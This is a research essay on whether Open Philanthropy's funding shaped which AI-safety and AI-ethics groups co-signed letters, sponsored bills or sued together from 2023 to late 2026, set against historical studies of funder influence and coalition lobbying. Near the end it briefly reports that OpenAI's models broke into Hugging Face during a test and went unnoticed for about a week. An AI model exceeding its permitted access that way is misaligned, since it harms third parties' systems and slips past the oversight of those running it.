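Historical records provide much better evidence of a funder redirecting a movement. *The Price of Civil Rights* (Francis, 2019) examines how the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) moved from fighting lynching to fighting segregated schools. The NAACP's main funder in that period was the American Fund for Public Service (the Garland Fund). Francis read both organisations' archives and coded the NAACP's board minutes from 1911 to 1940 by how often they covered racial violence, education, labour and voting.

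No foundation had supported the NAACP before the Garland Fund became involved, and by 1925 the NAACP was badly short of money. In 1929 a committee of the fund proposed a civil rights campaign costing about $300,000. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching, then the NAACP's most important issue. The fund's Morris Ernst then pressed Walter White of the NAACP for a cheaper plan. White delayed, asked what Ernst wanted, and finally sent a draft "along the lines which you suggested". In 1930 the fund's board voted six to five for a plan that promised $100,000 for lawsuits and no longer included work against racial violence.

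The Great Depression then shrank the fund's assets, and the NAACP was left with about $10,000. Its lawyer, Charles Hamilton Houston, decided this was enough for only one issue and chose education. That work eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 Supreme Court decision against segregated schools. Francis believes the decision would not have happened without the fund's money.

Francis calls this process "movement capture", in which a funder uses its money to influence what a civil rights organisation works on. Other scholars think the NAACP strategically chose an issue that would keep it solvent. Francis accepts that this is part of the explanation, but argues that it ignores how little power Black leaders had with white donors. White's letters support Francis's claim that the fund applied pressure. Houston's decision fits the strategic explanation better, although he was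 choosing from the options the fund had left him.

Foundations have put similar pressure on other movements. In a Niskanen Center interview, Erica Kohl-Arenas described how foundations repeatedly encouraged the farm worker movement to provide services instead of pursuing radical politics.

Francis expects funders to have the most power when an organisation is new, short of money, or has few other donors. Many safety groups were new in 2023, and Open Philanthropy was by far the best-known donor in their field. But several of them were founded to work on AI risk, so they had no earlier agenda for the money to displace. Connell's account of Johns Hopkins is a closer parallel to the NAACP case, but it lacks comparable archival evidence. A possible co-signer may worry that a partner who depends on one donor could change position when the donor does, leaving the other signers without its support.

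### Distrust inside the safety camp

People who share Open Philanthropy's fear of extinction have also avoided its grantees. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a personal guide to AI policy groups on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a rule of thumb against funding anything the foundation had funded. The donor was 80 percent confident that the foundation had bad judgment on AI policy, and believed that it preferred groups that behaved "respectably", played down extinction and did not work against AI companies. In 2023, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US similarly complained that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause because they could lose influence with the companies.

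The donor's main reason was tactical. The guide argues that rules companies like will not be strict enough, so campaigners should oppose the companies even if they risk losing. It cites Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI as cooperation that failed, because the money made OpenAI richer but no safer. This disagreement is mostly about strategy and requires no suspicion of hidden aims. But the donor spent only an hour or two on each group and used the foundation's name as a shortcut for judging them. A busy organisation could easily do the same when invited to co-sign.

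The rule was not absolute. The guide praises the Center for AI Safety, which had received $9 million from Open Philanthropy, and gives the center's existing wealth as one reason not to donate to it.

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the foundation's grants on AI policy, posts on the same forum as lukeprog. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, he wrote that people who think superintelligence would kill everyone should be encouraged to argue it "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. He was less certain of the danger himself. His statement is some evidence against the charge that the foundation wanted people to speak softly. But Elmore was complaining about grants, and encouraging people to speak doesn't mean funding them. A list of the pause campaigns that applied for money, with the foundation's reasons for each decision, would be much better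 evidence.

Safety donors also had doubts about Horizon, but for almost the opposite reason from Raji and Venkatasubramanian. The forum post *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled* warned that most of Horizon's staff and fellows were not worried about existential risk, and that many people had not realised this. One commenter thought some fellows were "actively working against x-risk", apparently meaning that they opposed efforts to reduce it. Another, who thought both goals worthwhile, replied that Horizon seemed to mix people who feared extinction with people who wanted technology policy to go well.

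The evidence in the discussion came mostly from private conversations, and its original author added that some people reported different experiences. Still, the complaints support Horizon's claim that it does not select fellows for their belief in extinction risk, since donors who wanted it to do so would be unlikely to be disappointed if it secretly did. The complaints also show that disclosure would help people with opposite worries. One participant called Horizon "pretty opaque" and had written to it without getting a reply, and Politico had also received no answer about Horizon's funding.

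Others in the discussion disagreed about how to judge an ally. One participant objected to sorting people by whether they belonged to "my tribe" and suggested asking what they would tell a senator about AI, or what they would work on if they could choose. Another answered that the safety camp had been "burnt many times" by giving money to people who only said they cared. Questions about priorities would help a group considering a joint letter judge a partner by what it will do rather than by its connections.

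### What groups gain from unlikely partners

The benefits of an unusual partner can sometimes outweigh these risks. In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) studied 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. A coalition of businesses and campaign groups is harder to organise than one of similar groups, and its members risk their reputations, but it can show policymakers that people with different interests agree. Junk found that more diverse coalitions were more successful on issues that attracted many lobbyists, and less successful on issues that attracted few.

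Junk's explanation is that when many groups are watching, politicians worry more about a backlash and coalition members have a stronger reason to settle their differences. Many groups were active on AI regulation by late 2023, so a joint letter from safety groups and civil rights groups should have been worth more than a few years earlier. It could have answered Representative Ted Lieu's complaint that groups with tech funding rarely raised present harms with him.

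American federal agencies usually ask for public comments before they adopt a rule, and groups often co-sign these comments. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, analysed co-signed comments on nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions of different kinds of organisation, but not from coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Coalitions also had more influence when they were larger, had more money, and worked on rules that attracted little attention.

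The last result seems to conflict with Junk's, but the two scholars studied different decisions. Agency staff writing a technical rule may want varied expertise even when the public isn't paying attention, while a politician may care more about which voters a decision will anger. Groups commenting on a federal standard for testing AI models might therefore benefit from a mixed list of signers even if the standard never made the news.

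Another study suggests that signing together is not enough to gain influence. Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, examined comments from 2004 to 2014 by groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. In coalitions, these groups were more likely to speak up for people with several disadvantages at once, such as poor women of colour. But coalition work alone did not make that advocacy influential, and the coalitions that had influence tended to have varied members and more money.

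Dwidar later recorded the behaviour of more than 20,000 organisations and 1,700 coalitions over seven years. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, she again reports that the coalitions that succeed are those with varied members and a structure that helps them learn and adapt.

These findings imply that a partner with Open Philanthropy's money would bring AI-ethics critics the resources and variety that seem to make coalitions effective, but that its wealth would also make it a threatening rival. Sharing control of the letter, or letting the poorer group lead, would reduce that threat while keeping the benefits of the money.

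Neither scholar's results show how often distrust prevents cooperation. Junk studied coalitions that already existed, and Dwidar studied comments that groups had already signed, so neither dataset includes refusals. The successful coalitions may also have been those whose members trusted each other from the start. Small coalitions may need that trust more, because each member is easier to notice. In *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, Newmark and Nownes (2025) surveyed more than 2,000 lobbyists across all 50 states and found that most coalitions had ten members or fewer.

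Groups can limit the risk by working together on one issue at a time. Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) examines how advocates for the poor lobbied Congress before the 1996 welfare reform. They had little money, so they joined with very different partners, chosen separately for each issue, to pool resources and show lawmakers that their concerns had wide support. Newspaper reports that Phinney cites described "odd allies" and abortion opponents worried about welfare cuts. Such groups could resist the same cut while still fighting each other over abortion. Similarly, a civil rights group could join a safety group in asking that AI companies report serious incidents, and still refuse to support licensing.

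## Who signed together, from the pause letter to late 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a safety group, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Within days, four researchers whose paper FLI had cited in support, including some of the best-known AI-ethics critics, published a reply attacking the letter. Politico didn't write about Open Philanthropy's fellows until October, more than six months later, so its article can't have caused that split. This makes the letter a useful baseline for judging what happened afterward.

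### The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" reply

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the pause letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Everyone else first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. *FLI Open Letters* gives a final count of 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that some early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. FLI then began checking new names.

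The four critics had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on large language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data, and they wanted the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and artists, to have a say. They also objected to FLI itself as a "longtermist organization" and called longtermism a dangerous ideology.

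Gebru and colleagues went too far in claiming that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. Synthetic media was one of the three harms they listed, and the letter's call for watermarks was a response to it. The letter, reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), also raises the loss of jobs and rejects leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". But FLI asked for nothing on the treatment of data labelers or the use of artists' work, so the critics had good reason to think their main concerns came second.

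One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, came closer to raising the question of money. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, she said the letter promoted a narrative that "benefits the supporters of FLI". Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major FLI donor that gave about $4.2 million in 2021. Also in 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave FLI cryptocurrency that Politico later valued at about $665 million. Open Philanthropy had made FLI a few much smaller grants in the 2010s. If Mitchell was talking about donors at all, and not just people who agreed with FLI, she probably didn't mean Open Philanthropy.

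FLI replied that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and harm to workers, and had supported the European Union's AI Act. The two sides also overlapped. Marc Rotenberg, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy works on rights and democratic values, signed the letter. In the same week, his group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new releases of GPT models.

### The extinction statement

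In a one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it by then (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023). They included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

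The statement was short enough to quote in full, as Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. Its brevity made it easy to sign, because nobody had to agree to a pause or a new regulator, but it also left out everything AI-ethics critics wanted from lawmakers. In Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*, critics pointed to biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and AI's use of resources.

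This was the first of the two texts to have an organiser with substantial funding from Open Philanthropy. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from the foundation in late 2022, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Yet critics objected to the statement on much the same grounds as FLI's letter. It is unclear how many of them had a chance to sign, so their criticism does not show that they declined an invitation. No member of the "Stochastic Parrots" group described receiving one.

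### Joint and separate letters in autumn 2023

Twelve days after Politico's first article, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, with Encode Justice, a youth group that later shortened its name to Encode. Encode's original subject was biased algorithms. It began in 2020 by campaigning against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. In the letter, the two groups asked congressional leaders for a licensing regime that would test advanced models for both bias and catastrophic risks. They wrote that AI governance "is not zero-sum" and rejected the choice between present and future harms as false.

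The letter shows that a safety group could find a partner with a background in algorithmic bias when the text included both groups' concerns. It doesn't show that the article had no effect, because FLI and its partner had probably begun work on the letter before the article appeared, and FLI was not one of Open Philanthropy's main grantees.

The wording also mattered to people who already worried about AI risk. Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at Berkeley, had declined to sign the earlier open letters but signed a paper on extreme risks with Hinton and Bengio that October. He told TIME that the paper's cautiously optimistic tone suited his view better.

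Other critics published their own statement around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Its signers included the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation* warned that treating "a narrow section of the AI industry" as the main experts could concentrate power further. These groups had a different message, about danger from companies, so avoiding a tainted partner would not have been their only reason to write separately.

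### California's SB 1047

Sponsoring SB 1047 together required more trust than signing a letter. In California, outside groups that sponsor a bill help write it and lobby for it, so they have to work together for months. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, and would have let the state sue them if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed.

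The bill had three such sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Economic Security California Action belongs to a network that usually campaigns on guaranteed income and corporate power, not extinction risk. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women also wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support. Hinton, Bengio and Musk backed the bill, and Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

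OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. So did several Democrats in Congress, including Zoe Lofgren, who had signed the House Science Committee's letter about the government's AI safety research. She thought the bill focused too much on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses. Her complaint resembled Deborah Raji's about Congress, but Lofgren based hers on the bill's text, not on who had paid its sponsors.

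Opponents of the bill brought up the links between one of its sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, and effective altruism. In July 2024 critics also pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety services and might have gained customers from the law. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the bill's investor opponents to do the same. The challenge was fair, because the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's most prominent critics, had a start-up funded by Andreessen Horowitz.

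After the attacks, Encode and Economic Security California Action, the other two sponsors of SB 1047, were still willing to work with someone who had come from Open Philanthropy. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. The two groups then co-sponsored its milder successor, SB 53, with the Secure AI Project, whose co-founder Nick Beckstead had once worked at Open Philanthropy. The Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as the third sponsor, and none of the groups gave a public reason for the change.

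### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a provision to their budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Demand Progress drafted a letter against it, and 141 organisations signed, including the Southern Poverty Law Center, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, and groups of workers at Amazon and Google. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 260 state legislators from all 50 states wrote separate letters opposing it. Safety groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, also campaigned against the provision. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

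Safety groups wanted states to pass laws like SB 53, and civil rights groups wanted to protect laws like Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, so both had a reason to join the campaign. They had to agree that states should be free to act, but not on what states should do. The campaign is good evidence that a common opponent can bring groups together, but weaker evidence of trust, because groups can send separate letters against the same bill without relying on each other.

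### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such systems could be safe and controllable and there was "strong public buy-in". The statement had 134,015 signatures by mid-2026, according to FLI.

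Hinton and Bengio signed again. The new names were mainly from politics, the armed forces and the media. CBS News lists Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser; and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, whom FLI had recruited to try to reach supporters of President Trump. CyberScoop reported that the organisers' concerns included national security and civil liberties as well as loss of control.

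The condition about public support addressed part of the 2023 criticism. Gebru and colleagues had wanted the people most affected by AI to help make decisions about it, and FLI now called for the public to have a say over the most powerful systems. But the statement still contained no demands about biased hiring tools or the treatment of data workers. Its broader support came mainly from across party lines, and much less from AI-ethics critics.

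### The Pro-Human Declaration

FLI's next document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), covered far more subjects. In early January 2026 about 90 people met at a hotel in New Orleans, not knowing who else would be there until they walked into the room. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside trade unionists and progressive organisers. FLI's Max Tegmark had invited many of them. The coalition published the declaration in March. Its 33 principles include a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, liability for developers, protection for children, rights over personal data and a rule against AI monopolies. One principle, headed "No Regulatory Capture", addresses the danger that Raji saw in licensing.

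FLI prepared this text very differently from the pause letter. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that the participants worked on it in several workshops and then approved it together. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend the New Orleans meeting but helped with the drafting. Nguyen reports that 94 percent of those present supported even the least popular principle.

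FLI invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky of FLI said companies had come to dominate the discussion at other events because of their size and money. Excluding them removed one group of rich partners that smaller groups might have feared, but FLI, the organiser, was itself wealthy and was about to spend up to $8 million on advertising.

By May 2026 the signers included the safety groups Encode, ControlAI and PauseAI, along with Public Citizen, Common Cause, Demand Progress's education fund and the privacy-focused Tech Justice Law. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute and now runs Signal, signed as an individual. So did Mike Kubzansky and two other leaders of the Omidyar Network. Some members of the network had received Jeff Alstott's confidential licensing plan in 2023.

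The number of names on the declaration means little because the list includes duplicates, small firms and a 12-year-old. It is more useful to check which civil rights groups signed, since they had been building their own alliance in 2023. Politico named four organisers of their Capitol Hill briefing that September: Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives. Of these, only Public Citizen signed the declaration. Nobody who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" signed it, nor did Raji, the AI Now Institute or Gebru's research institute, DAIR.

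None of these people and organisations appears to have explained their absence, and some may never have been invited. One possible reason is that none of the declaration's 33 principles mentions racial bias, discrimination, facial recognition or police surveillance. A civil rights group would have found much to agree with in the declaration but little about its own work. In its 2023 letter with Encode, FLI had asked for tests of bias and discrimination before a company could release a model. It may have left the subject out of the declaration to keep conservatives in the coalition, or the participants may not have raised it. Some of those absent may also have been unwilling to appear beside Bannon.

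Several Open Philanthropy grantees are also missing from the list. Staff from the Center for AI Safety and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed, but neither organisation did. That could reflect caution on either side, or just internal rules that make it easier for an employee to sign than for an organisation.

The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but added a public note that the provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Such a note is an easy way for a cautious partner to join without endorsing every detail.

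### The Pro-Human Assembly

The coalition's members agreed less when they discussed policy. On 15 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon appeared at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which FLI held to press Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Both criticised the power of the technology industry. But Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology, according to Curi's *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (2026).

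Weingarten had described the alliance from the start as a partnership of political opponents. She said her union could press for child safety on its own, but lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some conservatives joined in. The declaration's signers could support the same principles and still fight each other over the resulting bill.

Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) notes that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismissed FLI's work as "AI doomerism" and attacked its supposed effect on innovation and competition with China. Having different donors therefore did not protect FLI from hostility, though these opponents were unlikely to sign anyway.

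### Public Citizen's lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026).

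Public Citizen, which had helped hold the Capitol Hill briefing about civil rights three years earlier, was now asking a judge for something more drastic than FLI's six-month pause. In their complaint, the plaintiffs wrote about products "that could kill us all", the sort of language that many AI-ethics critics had ridiculed in 2023.

A joint lawsuit also requires more trust than a letter. The plaintiffs have to agree on a legal strategy and on whether to accept a settlement, and the companies may demand their documents. Three of the four had signed the Pro-Human Declaration in the spring, so FLI's coalition may have helped them find each other, though they may well have been in contact already.

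Public Citizen still cares about present harms. The plaintiffs relied partly on cyberattacks that AI systems had already carried out and on the companies' own warnings. The consumer-protection argument in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) would apply to a dangerous car as well as to a dangerous AI model. Public Citizen could therefore join people worried about extinction while keeping its usual view that companies must not sell unsafe products.

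### The statement against Anthropic

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published six days later and the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, is the most direct test of the charges against Open Philanthropy. Its signers declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself, of weakening its safety pledges and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

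Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, wrote that the center had led the statement and that more than 1,000 people had signed it within a week. So a group that Open Philanthropy had helped to fund was attacking Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the foundation. Holden Karnofsky, once the foundation's chief executive, had led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety policy in February 2026. The center was also making a version of the regulatory capture charge that Raji had made in 2023. If the money came with an expectation that grantees would protect Anthropic, the center did not meet it.

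This evidence is not conclusive. Dustin Moskovitz had already given up his personal stake in Anthropic and was calling for the company to slow down. The center may also have other loyalties. Hendrycks became an adviser to Elon Musk's xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, in 2023, and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin was among the signers. A critic could see a financial motive in those ties, but not one connected to Open Philanthropy.

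The signers had very little else in common. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, named Thomas Wolf, the co-founder of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who leads a movement to speed up AI development. They signed alongside Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Rumman Chowdhury, a well-known AI-ethics researcher who once led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, also signed. She is the clearest example of someone from the AI-ethics camp signing a text organised by an Open Philanthropy grantee.

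The Center for AI Safety was more open about its role in some places than in others. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), it announced that it had "joined" a coalition of prominent figures, but in its newsletter a week later it claimed leadership. A signer who asked directly would presumably have learned the truth, but someone relying on the announcement might not have realised that the organiser was a safety group with its own donors. That kind of uncertainty can make partners suspicious.

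### The cases compared

The table leaves out the two statements from late 2023 that each came mainly from one camp. "Other camps" means supporters outside the safety groups.

| Date and case | Demand | Organiser | Organiser's known funders | Safety groups or researchers? | Other camps | Stated reasons for opposing or staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, pause letter | Six-month pause on models above GPT-4 | FLI | Buterin, Musk Foundation | Yes | Technology figures, some digital rights advocates | Hype, longtermism, neglect of present harms |
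| May 2023, extinction statement | Make extinction risk a global priority | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy | Yes | Heads of AI companies | Neglect of present harms |
| October 2023, licensing letter | Licences that cover bias and catastrophe | FLI and Encode | For FLI, as above | Yes | Youth group with roots in algorithmic justice | None known |
| 2024, SB 1047 | Safety duties for the largest models | Three co-sponsors | Open Philanthropy, for the Center for AI Safety | Yes | Economic justice group, actors' union, women's group | Hypothetical risks, harm to innovation, wrong models covered |
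| May 2025, letter on state laws | Keep states free to regulate AI | Demand Progress | Small donors and foundations | Campaigned on the same side | Civil rights, privacy and labour groups | None known |
| October 2025, superintelligence statement | Ban until safe and publicly supported | FLI | As above | Yes | Conservatives, Democrats, former military leaders | None known |
| March 2026, Pro-Human Declaration | 33 principles | FLI | As above | Yes | Unions, churches, consumer groups, some AI-ethics critics | None known |
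| September 2026, Pro-Human Assembly | Faster action by Congress | FLI | As above | Yes | Progressives and nationalist conservatives | None known |
| 12 November 2026, lawsuit | Halt to new models | Four plaintiffs | Public Citizen takes no corporate money | Yes | Consumer and child safety groups | None known |
| 18 November 2026, Anthropic statement | Reject Anthropic's claim to be safe | Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy in earlier years | Yes | AI-ethics researcher, open-source developers, accelerationists | None known |

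### Whether Open Philanthropy's money changed who signed

No group is on record refusing to sign any of these texts because of Open Philanthropy's money. Mitchell's comment about FLI's "supporters" comes closest, but it concerned a different organisation with different donors. Most of the people who attacked SB 1047's sponsors over their interests opposed the bill, so they were not potential partners put off by the money.

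Silence is weak evidence, because a cautious organisation would probably ignore an invitation or say it was too busy rather than insult a large foundation in public. Comparing two groups is another way to look for an effect. If Open Philanthropy's money were the main obstacle, AI-ethics critics should have been friendlier to FLI, which had little of it, than to the Center for AI Safety, which had a lot. In spring 2023 they rejected both groups' texts, for similar reasons. By 2026, both groups had won over at least some people from outside the safety camp.

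The comparison is far from perfect. FLI persuaded organisations such as Public Citizen to sign, while Chowdhury signed the Center for AI Safety's statement as an individual, who risks less than an organisation. One would expect that difference if organisations were wary of the foundation's grantees, but the partners on SB 1047 were also organisations, and they worked with the center's lobbying arm for most of a year. The two organisers also asked for different things in 2026, so the effect of their donors cannot be separated from the effect of their demands.

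The content of each text's demands explains more of the record. The texts that drew the sharpest objections from AI-ethics critics were mostly about future systems, while Encode, which had a background in algorithmic bias, signed when FLI included bias. The superintelligence statement does not fit this pattern neatly, since it attracted a wide range of people without addressing present harms. But its new supporters were mainly conservatives and national security figures, and the omission of bias was not what had kept them from signing earlier texts. Most of the 2023 civil rights alliance did not sign the Pro-Human Declaration, which fits the pattern better.

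A common opponent can bring in people who would not sign for the content alone. This happened most clearly with opposition to the ban on state laws, and again with opposition to Anthropic, which united Verdon and Soares even though they want nearly opposite futures for AI. FLI's Anthony Aguirre told Nguyen that the government had been the one institution able to restrain the companies and was now backing them. On this view, the coalition formed largely in response to the Trump administration and the AI companies.

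AI itself also changed, which gave lawmakers a specific threat to point to. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI did not notice for about a week. In September ten House members, seven Democrats and three Republicans, asked their leaders to pass AI legislation before a real catastrophe, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). The group included Valerie Foushee, who had once called existential risks distractions from the world of science fiction, and Ted Lieu, who in 2024 had wanted to know the specific threat before he would legislate.

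Incidents like these can help explain the House letter and Public Citizen's lawsuit, both of which cite them. But they came too late to explain the Pro-Human Declaration, which Public Citizen signed in March, months before the break-in at Hugging Face. Public Citizen's willingness to work with safety groups must have had an earlier cause.
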